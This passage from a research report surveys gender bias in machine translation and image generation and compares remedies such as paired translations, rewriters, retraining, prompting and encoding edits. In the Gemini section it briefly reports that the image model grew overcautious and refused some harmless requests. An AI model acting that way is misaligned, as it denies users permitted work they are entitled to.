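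Most housework came out masculine, including vacuuming, ironing and washing the dishes. Rózsavári considers whether this reflects a more equal division of chores in modern homes, but thinks the system more likely has no consistent pattern. Another possibility is that the system defaults to the masculine unless a strong association, such as the one between women and sewing, overrides it. The job results from other studies also fit this explanation.

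She also tested 15 plural phrases, and Google translated all of them into the masculine. This is weaker evidence of a stereotype, since the masculine plural is the traditional form for mixed groups. But one of the Hungarian phrases mentioned both judges and women judges, and Google reduced it to *los jueces* (the judges). A reader of the Spanish wouldn't know that the writer had chosen to mention the women.

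Some of the Spanish translations suggest that Google was translating from Hungarian through English. Rózsavári noticed that the Spanish often had an unnecessary *un* or *una* before the job, as in "he is *an* engineer", and called this an obvious Anglicism. The gender-neutral Hungarian word for a maintenance worker became *un hombre de mantenimiento*, a literal translation of "maintenance man". If so, the system may have chosen "he" or "she" when translating into English, then carried that choice into Spanish without showing the user the alternative.

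Rózsavári doesn't say when she ran her tests. She cites a web page accessed in September 2024, so she may have run them before Google last changed its translation model.

### What the service does now

Google still offers paired translations only in some cases. According to its help page as of June 2026, users can get both forms for single words in "several" languages, and for short phrases and sentences in "fewer". Google doesn't list the languages there but says more are "coming soon", as it did in an earlier version of the page, *Get gendered translations*.

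When Google shows a pair, it labels the translations as gender-specific and lists them alphabetically, so in English "feminine" comes before "masculine". This order at least avoids presenting the masculine form as the normal one. Another message warns that gender-specific translations are "limited", meaning the user may be seeing only one of several possible genders. The default remains, but the warning tells users that the gender may not have come from the source.

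The feature has spread slowly beyond the website. According to Google's earlier help page, it worked only in web browsers. Paired translations reached the iPhone app three years after the 2018 launch, the technology site XDA Developers reported. They then covered sentences from Turkish, Finnish, Persian and Hungarian into English, and from English into Spanish. The browser restriction is no longer listed on Google's current help page, but according to that page the feature still doesn't work with all Google Translate options.

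Longer and more complex sentences remain a problem. Fairslator's *Google Translate versus gender bias* reports that Google offers both forms for sentences like "I am a doctor" but often fails to do so for more complex ones. The writer makes a competing tool and ran no systematic test, but the claim fits Google's own description of a feature for short sentences.

One of his examples is a sentence about a nurse who keeps treating a patient after the doctor has stopped trying. If the target language requires a gender for all three people, the sentence has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible translations. Offering one "feminine" and one "masculine" translation covers only two of them. The labels also don't show which person they apply to, which matters most to users who can't read the target language. With "How do you like your new doctor?", a user might not know whether "feminine" refers to the doctor or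 to the person being asked.

Developers who use Google's translation API seem to have no access to the pairs. In a discussion group for the API, Alfred S (2020), in *How can I get both gender specific translations?*, asked how to get the two forms shown on the website. The reply was that the API didn't support them.

Devyanshi ran into the same limit in a later, undated thread on Google's forum, *Inquiry About Gender-Specific Translation in Google Cloud Translation API*. The API kept returning masculine verb forms in Hindi and Marathi text meant for a female character. The reply confirmed that developers couldn't select a gender and suggested building a custom model or correcting the text afterwards. Forum replies are weaker evidence than official documentation, and Google may have changed the API since.

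This gap matters because automatic systems have no user to choose between two translations. Vanmassenhove gave the example of a search engine or selection program that translates text internally. If it turns a neutral job title into a masculine one, it could overlook suitable candidates, and nobody would see the translation that caused the error.

In December 2025, Google announced that Google Translate would start using Gemini models for translations between English and nearly 20 languages (Yao, 2025, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*). The change began in the United States and India. In February 2026, Google added alternative translations with buttons for an explanation or a follow-up question (Sheets, 2026, *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates*). Both announcements concern idioms, tone and natural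 phrasing, and neither mentions gender.

A user could presumably ask the new feature whether a doctor might be a woman, but only after noticing the problem, which many users won't. Google's translation products handle around 1 trillion words a month, according to Sheets (2025) in *New AI-powered live translation and language learning tools in Google Translate*.

The new models could improve some translations and make others worse. In the Turkish subtitle test, the Gemini chatbot used context much better than Google Translate, but was much less likely to give both gendered forms or avoid a pronoun when the context didn't indicate gender. The test used 2024 versions, and the chatbot didn't have the website's rewriter. If Google keeps the rewriter and applies it to Gemini's output, users could get translations that use context better without losing the second translation.

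## Trials of other remedies in translation

Google's rewriter edits a finished translation without changing the translation model. Other researchers have extended that idea, retrained the model, or given a language model better instructions. All three approaches can weaken the masculine default, but the trials use such different sentences and scoring rules that comparing their main results would be misleading.

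### Microsoft's rewriter with a neutral option

*Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) presents GATE X-E, a set of 5,828 Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Persian sentences with human translations into English. Where the source doesn't specify someone's gender, annotators wrote the usual feminine and masculine translations and added a neutral one if it sounded natural. In about 23% of the sentences, the source specifies everyone's gender, so a good system should offer no alternatives.

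Their rewriter uses GPT-3.5 to replace every gendered pronoun with a form of singular "they", then a lookup table to produce the masculine and feminine versions. Starting with the neutral version avoids the ambiguity of "her" and "his", because each form of "they" has only one masculine and one feminine counterpart. If the neutral sentence is "The teacher compared my poem with one of theirs", the others must end in "his" and "hers".

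With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 produced the correct neutral sentence 97% to 99% of the time, depending on the source language, compared with 94% to 96% for an older rule-based program. The masculine and feminine versions were correct about 99% of the time. The original translation is left unchanged, so the method can introduce errors only in the alternatives. Most of these errors were unrelated changes to the wording or cases in which GPT-3.5 wrongly labelled a sentence as needing no change.

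These results cover the easier part of the problem. The researchers removed all sentences with gendered nouns such as "mother" and tested the rewriter on the remaining 2,654, fewer than half of the set. They also started from human translations, which contain fewer mistakes than machine translations.

The removed sentences show why nouns are harder. The Turkish *kardeş* means a brother or a sister, while *kız kardeş* means only a sister. Either can be translated as "He asked his sister if she would visit", but only *kardeş* also allows a version with "brother". A rewriter that takes only the English as input can't determine which Turkish term the writer used.

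The rewriter also gives everyone in a sentence the same gender. It can turn "She gave him her umbrella" into "She gave her her umbrella" or "He gave him his umbrella", but not into "He gave her his umbrella".

### Apple's separate choice for each person

*Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini and colleagues, 2024) describes a method developed at Apple that removes this restriction. A sentence that mentions *n* people of unspecified gender has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible translations, so the paper's example, "The secretary was angry with the boss", has four in Spanish.

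The model doesn't write them all out. It produces one translation and gives both forms wherever gender makes a difference:

(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa)

It also links each pair of forms to a person in the English sentence. If the user makes the secretary a woman, the noun and adjective change together to *secretaria* and *enojada*, and the word for the boss stays the same.

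Ordinary training data contains only one translation of each sentence, so Garg and colleagues built a pipeline to add the missing gendered translations. One model finds the people whose gender is not specified in the English sentence. Another turns the existing human translation into an all-masculine and an all-feminine version, choosing only between gendered forms of the same words. The pipeline then merges the two versions and links each difference to the person it refers to. A translation model trained on this data can produce the translation, the gendered alternatives and the links in one pass, without extra components.

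The test combined sentences that need alternatives with sentences whose context determines the gender. The table also uses BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation's wording matches that of a human translation. The gender gap is the difference between the BLEU scores for masculine and feminine versions.

| English into | Precision | Recall | Gender gap, before and after | General BLEU, before and after |
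|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94.3% | 92.0% | 10.4 → 1.0 | 26.0 → 26.0 |
| Portuguese | 92.2% | 94.4% | 12.5 → 1.1 | 44.6 → 44.1 |
| Italian | 93.7% | 89.4% | 11.6 → 3.2 | 27.9 → 27.6 |
| French | 87.3% | 86.7% | 8.1 → 0.8 | 46.3 → 45.8 |
| German | 86.7% | 87.5% | 8.6 → 0.8 | 31.6 → 31.6 |
| Russian | 80.7% | 77.2% | 5.3 → 1.5 | 25.6 → 24.9 |

The gender gap shrank by at least 70% in every language, and general translation quality fell by at most 0.7 points. However, precision and recall here measure only whether the model offered alternatives for the right sentences, and the alternatives could still contain mistakes. In Spanish, the model linked 92.5% of the pairs to the right person. If errors are independent, a sentence with three pairs will have all three links right about 79% of the time (0.925<sup>3</sup>). In a sentence about two people, a wrong link can produce *El secretario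 estaba enojada*, which describes the secretary with a masculine noun and a feminine adjective.

The pipeline also found more of the necessary changes than an earlier Microsoft rewriter. When both turned masculine Spanish translations into feminine ones, the pipeline's recall was 69%, compared with 40% for Microsoft's, but its precision was lower, at 90% compared with 95%.

### Retraining a small model to write "one"

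Zahraei and Emami tried to change how translation models assign gender by default. Their dataset has 3,950 short cases, each about a man and a woman. In 1,567 of them, the context shows whom the pronoun refers to. The pronoun is ambiguous in the rest, of which 1,593 involve a stereotype that could sway the choice and 790 have no obvious stereotype. GPT-4 drafted most of the English sentences, and people checked them and wrote 514 more.

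GPT-4 defaulted to masculine pronouns, much as Google Translate did. In sentences about leadership, it used masculine pronouns 4.3 times as often as feminine ones, compared with 5.9 times for Google Translate. For traits associated with women, GPT-4's ratio was 1.5.

The researchers then retrained mBART-50, a much smaller open translation model, on 5,430 examples. These were 1,810 cases about people with ordinary names, each in three versions with small changes in order or punctuation. The test set of 1,914 cases added titles such as "Duke and Duchess", family roles, and two languages that the retraining had left out, Estonian and Azerbaijani. The table averages the results over all six languages:

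| Correct pronoun | Context settles it | Stereotype possible | No obvious stereotype | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBART-50, retrained | 79.3% | 93.4% | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4 | 87.6% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 35.4% |
| Google Translate | 57.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 22.8% |
| mBART-50, original | 42.4% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 16.8% |

The overall scores, 87.6% for the small model and 35.4% for GPT-4, make the small model look far better than it is. In the two middle columns, the only correct answer is "one", as in "Sally and Adam are rivals. One runs faster." These cases make up 61% of the test, so a system that never uses "one" this way can't score above 39%. The retraining taught mBART-50 to write "one", but GPT-4 and Google Translate had no instruction to use it.

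GPT-4 wrote "they" in about 14% of the open cases. Counting all of these as correct would raise its total to roughly 44%, though this is generous because "They run faster" suggests that both rivals do. GPT-4 still used "he" or "she" in about four out of five open cases, so the scoring rule doesn't explain its default to gendered pronouns. However, the study didn't test GPT-4 when asked for a neutral pronoun, which would be the fair comparison.

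The first column is better evidence because either "he" or "she" is objectively correct in those sentences. Retraining nearly doubled mBART-50's accuracy, but GPT-4 was still eight points ahead. mBART-50's advantage also depended on the sentences being similar to its training examples. For titles and family roles, which those examples lacked, its accuracy was 73%, compared with 87% for GPT-4.

Retraining made the model worse at ordinary translation. On 1,497 general sentences, its BLEU score fell from 15 to 13, a loss of about an eighth, though Zahraei and Emami call it slight. Its score on COMET, which uses a trained model to judge quality, fell by 0.14 to 0.21 in all six languages. Apple's model may have avoided this because its training included the full set of ordinary translations, with alternatives added, whereas this model was retrained only on 5,430 short sentences about couples and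 colleagues.

### Retraining for Polish

Polish speakers often use masculine job titles for women, such as *polityk* (politician, masculine) for Ursula von der Leyen. Wróblewska and Żuk (2025), in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, tried to teach language models to name women and men explicitly. They retrained several open models on human-written examples of two tasks, correcting Polish texts and translating between Polish and English.

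Retraining on 23,532 examples greatly improved correction. After retraining, the best model, Bielik-11B, made 56% of the necessary changes, and 64% of its changes were right. Before retraining, with detailed written guidelines, it made at most 14% of the necessary changes, and fewer than 2% of its changes were right, partly because it also reworded text it should have left alone.

The model was retrained on only 1,728 translation examples. Its best BLEU score rose from 50.0 to 57.6 for Polish to English. For English to Polish, the direction that matters most for the masculine default, the best score with retraining was 35.0, lower than the 43.2 the original model reached with guidelines and a few examples. Wróblewska and Żuk blame the small number of training examples, which may have overwritten some of the model's existing ability to translate. BLEU scores the whole sentence, so it doesn't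 measure how often the model named women correctly.

### Asking a language model for alternatives

Instructions need no new training, so anyone with a chatbot can try them. In *GENDEROUS*, Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) wrote 510 English sentences such as "The clever assistant finished the work" and had four systems translate them into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch. When asked only for a translation, GPT-4o used masculine forms about 77% of the time on average in Greek, German and Spanish. In Dutch, 75% of its translations were neutral because most Dutch job titles can refer to people of any gender.

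The researchers then asked GPT-4o for all possible alternatives in terms of gender, but only for the 30 simplest sentences. They labelled the results by hand:

| | Greek | German | Spanish | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations per sentence | 2.4 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Correct translations | 97% | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Masculine | 47% | 29% | 43% | 7% |
| Feminine | 50% | 29% | 39% | 36% |
| Both forms in one translation | 0% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
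| Neutral or inclusive | 2% | 17% | 8% | 54% |

The output was more varied and mostly correct. Masculine and feminine forms appeared in nearly equal numbers because GPT-4o followed the instruction to list both, so the even split does not show that its default had changed. In Dutch, the request seems to have made neutral wording less common by prompting GPT-4o to add feminine titles that Dutch speakers seldom use.

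GPT-4o also had no consistent method. Some of its alternatives changed the phrase "finished the work" instead of the person's gender, which may have inflated the German count. Responses from EuroLLM, a smaller open model, included praise for the user's attention to gender but were incomplete or in English. Someone who builds a translation tool on such a model can't rely on getting a usable list.

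It is harder to get models to produce neutral and inclusive forms by prompting than to get a masculine and feminine pair. For *FairTranslate*, Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre (2025) gave four open models 806 English sentences whose reference translations use inclusive French, such as the pronoun *iel* and titles like *ingénieur.e*. When simply asked to translate, each model used such forms in at most five sentences. When the prompt asked for an unbiased translation and explained the French forms, Llama 3.3 70B used them in 86 sentences, Gemma 2 in 49, Llama 3.1 8B in 42 and Mistral in two.

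The instruction probably kept these numbers low. Under it, the models were to use inclusive forms only "if explicitly requested" and otherwise to use the masculine or feminine. In 310 of the 806 sentences, nothing in the English indicated anyone's gender, so the instruction gave no reason to use an inclusive form. Even among the other 496, which use singular "they", Llama 3.3's success rate was at most 17%. Jourdan and colleagues added the restriction because without it the models had put every sentence into inclusive French, including those about a "he" or a "she".

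The combined instruction lowered Llama 3.3's BLEU score by less than one point on sentences about men and women. Asking only for an unbiased translation lowered it by five to six points and produced just 19 inclusive sentences. Explaining the French forms without that request hardly lowered the score but produced only 12. Most of the gain therefore came from combining the two.

Results in Italian show a similar limit. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) reports that only 40% of outputs in its neutral-wording tasks were fully neutral, while 38% stayed fully gendered. Larger models sometimes did better, but often by adding *persona* (person) repeatedly.

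All these trials used models that companies have since replaced. Much of the 2026 research is about measuring bias, including the new benchmarks for Basque in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*. *FairQE* (2026) tests a remedy in which language models generate feminine, masculine and neutral versions of a translation, but it aims to make automatic quality scores fairer and doesn't change the translation a user receives. Newer models follow complex instructions better than GPT-4o did, and would probably produce both feminine and masculine forms more reliably. It is less certain whether they would also write natural neutral Greek or French.

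### Both forms or neutral wording

Showing both forms is most useful when the user knows the person being described. Someone writing to a female doctor in Spanish needs *doctora*, and a neutral paraphrase would be vaguer than the user wants. Both forms are also familiar words. However, somebody has to choose between them, and the number of choices grows with the number of people in the text.

Neutral wording doesn't require choosing a gender, but how natural it sounds depends on the target language. In English, singular "they" is common, and even GPT-3.5 could add it with almost no errors, but "one" often sounds unnatural. Dutch job titles are mostly neutral already. Wróblewska and Żuk call fully neutral language in Polish "largely unnatural", and GPT-4o found almost no neutral options in Greek. A single policy for all languages would therefore make some translations awkward for little benefit.

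None of these trials measured how easily people read the results. *What the Harm?* (2024), a study of people correcting translations, left out neutral and non-binary forms partly because these forms might take extra mental effort and some participants would know them better than others. This concern is a reason to test readability, but it doesn't yet show that neutral wording is hard to read.

A choice between masculine and feminine can leave non-binary people with no correct option, a limit of Apple's method that Garg and colleagues acknowledge. Neutral wording avoids calling anyone a man or a woman. *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (2024) distinguishes it from new pronouns and word endings, which make non-binary people visible instead of leaving everyone's gender unstated. A service that offers only neutral paraphrases may therefore still disappoint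 someone who uses *iel*.

Non-binary people do not agree on one solution either. *What about em?* (2023) surveyed 44 people, many of them non-binary or transgender, about how to translate pronouns. Some preferred a new pronoun and others preferred repeating the person's name, and the paper concludes that preferences are "as diverse as the community itself". The sample is small and self-selected, but it shows that no single neutral form will suit everyone. *Participatory Research as a Path to Community-Informed, Gender-Fair Machine Translation* (Gromann, Lardelli and colleagues, 2023) argues for involving queer and non-binary people, as well as translators, in designing translation systems, because a purely technical solution could misgender the people it is meant to help.

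Neutral wording suits long documents better than asking the user to choose a gender, at least where it reads naturally. Suppose a Spanish report has 20 sentences that mention the same engineer, and the service handles each sentence separately. With the 92% recall of Apple's model, the user would have to make the same choice about 18 times. The other two sentences would keep whatever gender the model had picked, so the engineer could still be masculine there even if the user chose the feminine every time.

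A better design would ask once about each person's gender and apply the answer throughout. Apple's links between words and people do this within a sentence, but a document needs links across sentences, such as from "the engineer" on page one to "she" on page three. Those links would also make the question unnecessary when a later sentence gives the engineer's gender. Microsoft's rewriter processes each sentence separately, so it would offer "he" as an alternative even if the previous sentence had called the engineer someone's mother.

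## Product changes and trials of remedies in image generation

A translation service can show "he" and "she" versions of a sentence side by side, but a portrait has to depict a particular person. Remedies for image generators are therefore meant to change how often women and men appear across many pictures. A developer can change the prompt, the numbers the text encoder makes from it, or the model's weights (the values it learned in training).

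### DALL-E 2 in July 2022

OpenAI announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that its image generator would generate images of people that better reflected the diversity of the world's population. The change applied to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI said it made the change at the system level but didn't explain how the change worked.

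Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked DALL-E 2 for "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK", according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image* (2022). A similar prompt produced a woman whose sign read "FEMALE". The system had apparently added a word to the end of each prompt, which the model drew on the sign. OpenAI confirmed to the magazine that it added a race and a gender to such prompts, with probabilities based on the world's population.

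For a prompt like "firefighter", the system added a randomly chosen gender and sent the prompt to the same generator as before. The target was a nearly equal gender split for every job, because about half the world's people are women. Casey Fiesler, who studies AI ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, called this approach a "band-aid" in The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases*, because the bias was still in the model. She also thought it was better than nothing, since people see only the output.

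As evidence, OpenAI said that users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. This is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because a twelvefold increase could be from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The question also combined race with gender, so the answer doesn't show how many more women appeared. OpenAI declined to give New Scientist access to run its own tests.

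The outside evidence conflicts. The Daily Beast reported that pictures of CEOs went from almost all white men to a much more diverse group. But Naik and Nushi's 2023 audit found almost no women among DALL-E 2's CEOs and computer programmers. If the system had been adding "female" to about half of those prompts, women should have been common. The audit may have used pictures made before the change, or accessed the model in a way that didn't include the change.

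In the same period, OpenAI and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, also blocked some prompts that seemed likely to produce offensive pictures. Heikkilä (2023) reported that software from the AI company Hugging Face showed how limited the two companies' fixes were.

### Gemini in February 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024 and stopped it from drawing people about three weeks later. The best-known mistakes were images of people of colour in German uniforms from the Second World War. Those mistakes concerned race, but a system can make the same kind of mistake with gender, for example by drawing a medieval pope as a woman.

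Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. He said the tuning failed to account for prompts that clearly shouldn't produce a range, and that the model also became more cautious over time and refused some harmless requests. He didn't say whether the tuning had changed users' prompts, the model's weights or both.

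Google Translate's paired translations also depend on recognising when gender is unspecified. Johnson reported how often that system did this correctly, but Raghavan gave no such figure for Gemini.

Suppose 900 of every 1,000 prompts for pictures of people leave gender open and 100 determine it. A system that varies gender every time has a recall of 100%, because it varies gender for all 900 open prompts. Its precision is 90%, even though it gets all 100 of the other prompts wrong.

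A prompt can determine gender without containing the word "man" or "woman". "The King of France" does so because kings are male by definition, and "the Pope" does so because all popes have been men. Most medieval blacksmiths were men, but some women did the work, so the most accurate set of pictures for "a medieval blacksmith" would include a few women. A system that can only produce an equal split or no variation will get this prompt wrong.

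NPR (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing and a better launch process. Google began to bring back pictures of people in August 2024 with a newer model, Imagen 3, starting with paying users in English. Google's *New in Gemini* announcement cited technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for failures.

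### Company figures from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contains the most detailed figures from a company, comparing DALL-E 3 with its replacement, 4o image generation. OpenAI generated 20 pictures from each prompt, using prompts for individuals, such as "a doctor", and groups, such as "three construction workers".

| | DALL-E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
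| Men, prompts for one person | 86% | 79% |
| One-person prompts that produced both genders | 35% | 46% |
| Entropy, one-person prompts | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Men, prompts for groups | 61% | 56% |
| Group prompts that produced both genders | 95% | 100% |
| Entropy, group prompts | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| People match a history or context that settles who they are | 92% | 97% |

Entropy measures how even a split is, from 0 when everyone has the same gender to 1 when men and women are equally common. If *p* is the share of men, the formula is:

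entropy = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

The newer model did better on every row, but it still defaulted strongly to one gender when asked for a picture of one person. More than half of the one-person prompts gave the same gender 20 times in a row. A prompt that produced women 14% of the time in the long run would give 20 men in a row only 5% of the time, so most of these prompts must produce one gender almost every time.

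The entropy figure suggests the same thing. If every prompt had produced 79% men, the entropy would have been 0.74, but OpenAI reported 0.27, which is about what a 95:5 split would give. Assuming that OpenAI averaged the entropy over prompts, the 21% of people who were women must have been concentrated in certain prompts. OpenAI didn't publish results by job, so readers can't check whether those prompts were for nurses and other stereotypically female jobs.

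The last row reports tests for the mistake that led to the Gemini pause, using prompts such as "the founding fathers", and covers race as well as gender. The new model showed more varied people when the prompt left their demographics open and made fewer mistakes when it didn't, so a model can improve at both. OpenAI didn't say how many prompts it used.

Outsiders who tested image models also found strong gender defaults. GPT Image 1, the version of this model that OpenAI sells to developers, drew almost only men for stereotypically male jobs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew mostly women when Balestri's prompts mentioned no job. Google may have overcorrected an earlier male default, but an audit of the output can't establish that.

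OpenAI's target has also changed. In 2022, it wanted pictures to reflect the world's population. In 2025, it wrote that its figures didn't imply a single correct balance, and that it eventually wanted pictures to reflect the user's location. It also planned to use entropy and the share of prompts with mixed results as key measures of progress.

OpenAI did not publish either measure for its next two major releases. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) report how often the safety systems stop sexual, violent and other prohibited pictures, but neither has any figures on gender. OpenAI may still measure gender balance privately, but outsiders can't tell from these documents whether the newer models are more balanced.

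Tests of picture quality don't show whether a model stereotypes by gender. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* page describes human ratings of qualities such as text, style and reasoning. Someone who rates pictures of engineers one at a time can give each picture full marks without noticing that all the engineers are men.

### Asking for diversity in the prompt

Users can add instructions to a commercial model's prompt, though they can't change its weights. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested this on five models and five jobs. One plain prompt was "A CEO in an office". The longer version also asked for a single person, a realistic style, no stereotypes, and diversity of gender and ethnicity "across the batch". Each model made about 10 pictures per job with each version, and people labelled them.

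The table shows women's share with the plain prompt and then with the longer one:

| | CEO | Software engineer | Nurse | Teacher | Athlete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70% → 100% | 60% → 100% | 30% → 29% | 70% → 60% | 90% → 71% |
| Imagen 4 | 50% → 90% | 0% → 90% | 100% → 40% | 100% → 100% | 40% → 100% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56% → 33% | 0% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 90% → 100% | 40% → 22% |
| SDXL Turbo | 0% → 60% | 0% → 30% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 100% |
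| Grok-2 Image | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 10% |

Women's average share across the 25 combinations rose from 52% to 75%, but the average distance from an equal split barely changed, from 37.0 to 36.6 percentage points. The instruction often replaced a set of men with a set of women. In Grok-2's images of CEOs, the share of women went from 31 points below their share of US chief executives to 69 points above it.

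The prompt's wording may explain part of this. The study's published sample code requests one picture at a time, so the model generates each one without access to the rest of the batch it is supposed to make diverse. If it responds to "avoid stereotypes" by drawing a woman as CEO, it will probably do the same for the next request, because the prompt is identical.

Asking for diversity should also have produced more male nurses, but only Imagen 4 moved far in that direction, and three models still drew every nurse as a woman. These models seem to have treated "diversity" partly as a request for women, regardless of which gender was already more common.

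With so few pictures, only the largest changes are reliable. The margin of error for 10 pictures is about 31 points when the true split is near even, so the fall in the share of women among FLUX's CEOs from 56% to 33% could be chance, while Grok-2's change from 0% to 100% is too large to be. Figures of 29% and 71% are impossible with 10 pictures, so some results come from even fewer, probably two and five out of seven.

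The DALL-E 3 results also differ from OpenAI's own. With the plain prompts, women averaged 64% of the people in the five jobs, compared with 14% in OpenAI's one-person test. Most of the people in Raza and colleagues' pictures were Asian, while OpenAI classed 90% of the people in its own pictures as white. The choice of jobs is unlikely to explain both differences.

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the language model GPT-4 writes a more detailed prompt before DALL-E 3 generates an image. The two tests may therefore have used different hidden prompts, even though the model name was the same.

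### How one correction can overshoot

An instruction that works for CEOs can be far too strong for another job. Suppose the instruction multiplies the odds of drawing a woman by the same number for every job. If women make up 5% of the CEOs in a generator's pictures, the odds are 5 to 95, and multiplying them by 19 gives an equal split. The table applies this multiplier of 19 to two other jobs. The starting shares are invented, and the workforce shares are the US figures used in the audits.

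| Job | Women in the workforce | Women in pictures, before | Women in pictures, after | Amplification gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 31% | 5% | 50% | −26 → +19 points |
| Cleaner | 46% | 40% | 93% | −6 → +47 points |
| Nurse | 87% | 95% | 99.7% | +8 → +13 points |

Before the correction, the share of women in images of cleaners was within 10 percentage points of both an equal split and their share of the workforce. Afterwards, it was far from both. A developer who checked only the images of CEOs would consider the correction a success. The average share of women across the three jobs also rose from 47% to 81%, so a developer who wanted an equal split would have got closer to it by leaving the generator unchanged.

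The share of women among Imagen 4's athletes rose from 40% to 100%, which is close to this example, although real models don't apply one multiplier to every job.

Picking a gender at random for each picture, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2, avoids this problem. The gender is in the prompt, so the shares come out near 50% whatever the model's default was. But this also means that only half of the nurses pictured are women, 37 points below women's share of the nursing workforce. Using different probabilities for each job could make the pictures match the workforce, but would require a reliable figure for every job that users might type.

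### Editing the prompt's encoding

*FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) changes the numbers that the text encoder produces from a prompt, but not the prompt's words. The method starts with a small set of prompts that state a person's gender, such as "a lady playing computer", and compares the encodings of the male and female prompts to find the directions in which they differ.

It then looks for a simplified version of the encoding that keeps as much information as possible with as little gender as possible. If *P* describes the directions to keep, the method minimises:

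−(variation kept by *P*) + λ × (difference between the genders kept by *P*)

A larger λ removes more gender information but may also remove other details. When a user enters a new prompt, the method keeps only the chosen directions. It then adds a random push towards "male" or "female", with a size drawn from the original prompts. The generator then produces a picture as usual.

As a much simplified example, suppose an encoding has only two numbers, the first for gender (negative means male) and the second for the job, and "firefighter" is (−3, 8). Removing gender gives (0, 8). The random push might then make it (−2, 8) for one picture and (2, 8) for the next, so the first shows a male firefighter and the second a female one.

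Fu and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 3, generating 12 pictures for each of 100 jobs. They used DeepFace to label gender. Their fairness score is twice the share of the less common of the two genders, so an equal split scores 1 and a set of only men scores 0. They scored the match to the prompt with CLIP, and picture quality with a model trained on people's ratings.

| Method | Fairness score | Share of the less common gender | Match to the prompt | Picture quality |
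|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.167 | 8% | 0.785 | 0.574 |
| Adding an instruction such as "Please avoid gender bias" | 0.292 | 15% | 0.755 | 0.601 |
| Writing a gender into each prompt | 0.732 | 37% | 0.766 | 0.586 |
| FairImagen | 0.560 | 28% | 0.771 | 0.541 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) | 0.547 | 27% | 0.772 | 0.549 |
| SDID | 0.507 | 25% | 0.776 | 0.553 |
| TBIE | 0.350 | 18% | 0.782 | 0.567 |
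| ITI-GEN | 0.270 | 14% | 0.769 | 0.528 |
| FairQueue | 0.197 | 10% | 0.809 | 0.621 |

FairImagen more than tripled the share of the less common gender, but the match to the prompt fell by about 2% and picture quality by about 6%. Some of the drop in match may be an artefact, because CLIP, which scores the match, associates some jobs with men. It could give a good picture of a female firefighter a lower score than one of a male firefighter.

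Fu and colleagues conclude that FairImagen beats all the other methods of its type. For gender alone, it leads CDA by only 0.013, less than the standard deviation of 0.024 in its own score across runs with different random starting points. Its advantage is much clearer when the methods correct gender and race together, with a gender score of 0.537 compared with 0.362 for CDA.

Writing a gender into each prompt worked better than any of these. Fu and colleagues treat it as an upper bound because a person has to write the prompts. But OpenAI automated something very similar in 2022, so the labour is not much of an obstacle for a company.

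Its score is also surprisingly low. Half the prompts specified men and half specified women, so the score would be 1 if the generator followed every prompt and every label was correct. Either Stable Diffusion sometimes ignored the requested gender or DeepFace mislabelled some people. If DeepFace mislabelled people, the other methods' scores are probably too low as well.

Much of FairImagen's improvement comes from the random push. In a separate comparison, the unedited encoding scored 0.136. Removing gender and then adding ordinary random noise scored 0.167, hardly any better, but a random push towards one gender or the other raised the score to 0.455. Even when a prompt has no trace of gender, the generator still has to draw a person, and it can default to the gender it learned to associate with firefighters. Without the push, the men in the pictures could also look unnaturally neutral.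 One firefighter, for example, lost his beard.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, removed gender without adding such a push, and the effect was small. They trained a simple classifier to recognise gender from encodings, deleted the direction it relied on, and repeated this until they had removed five. They then replaced the deleted part with the same neutral average for every prompt.

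In a test on SDXL with 83 jobs and 10 pictures per job, the method reduced the more common gender's average share from 83% to 79%. Even a perfectly balanced generator would average about 62%, because it would rarely draw exactly five men and five women. The method therefore closed only about a fifth of the gap. It also reduced how often SDXL drew the wrong gender when the prompt specified one, from 2.4% of pictures to 0.8%.

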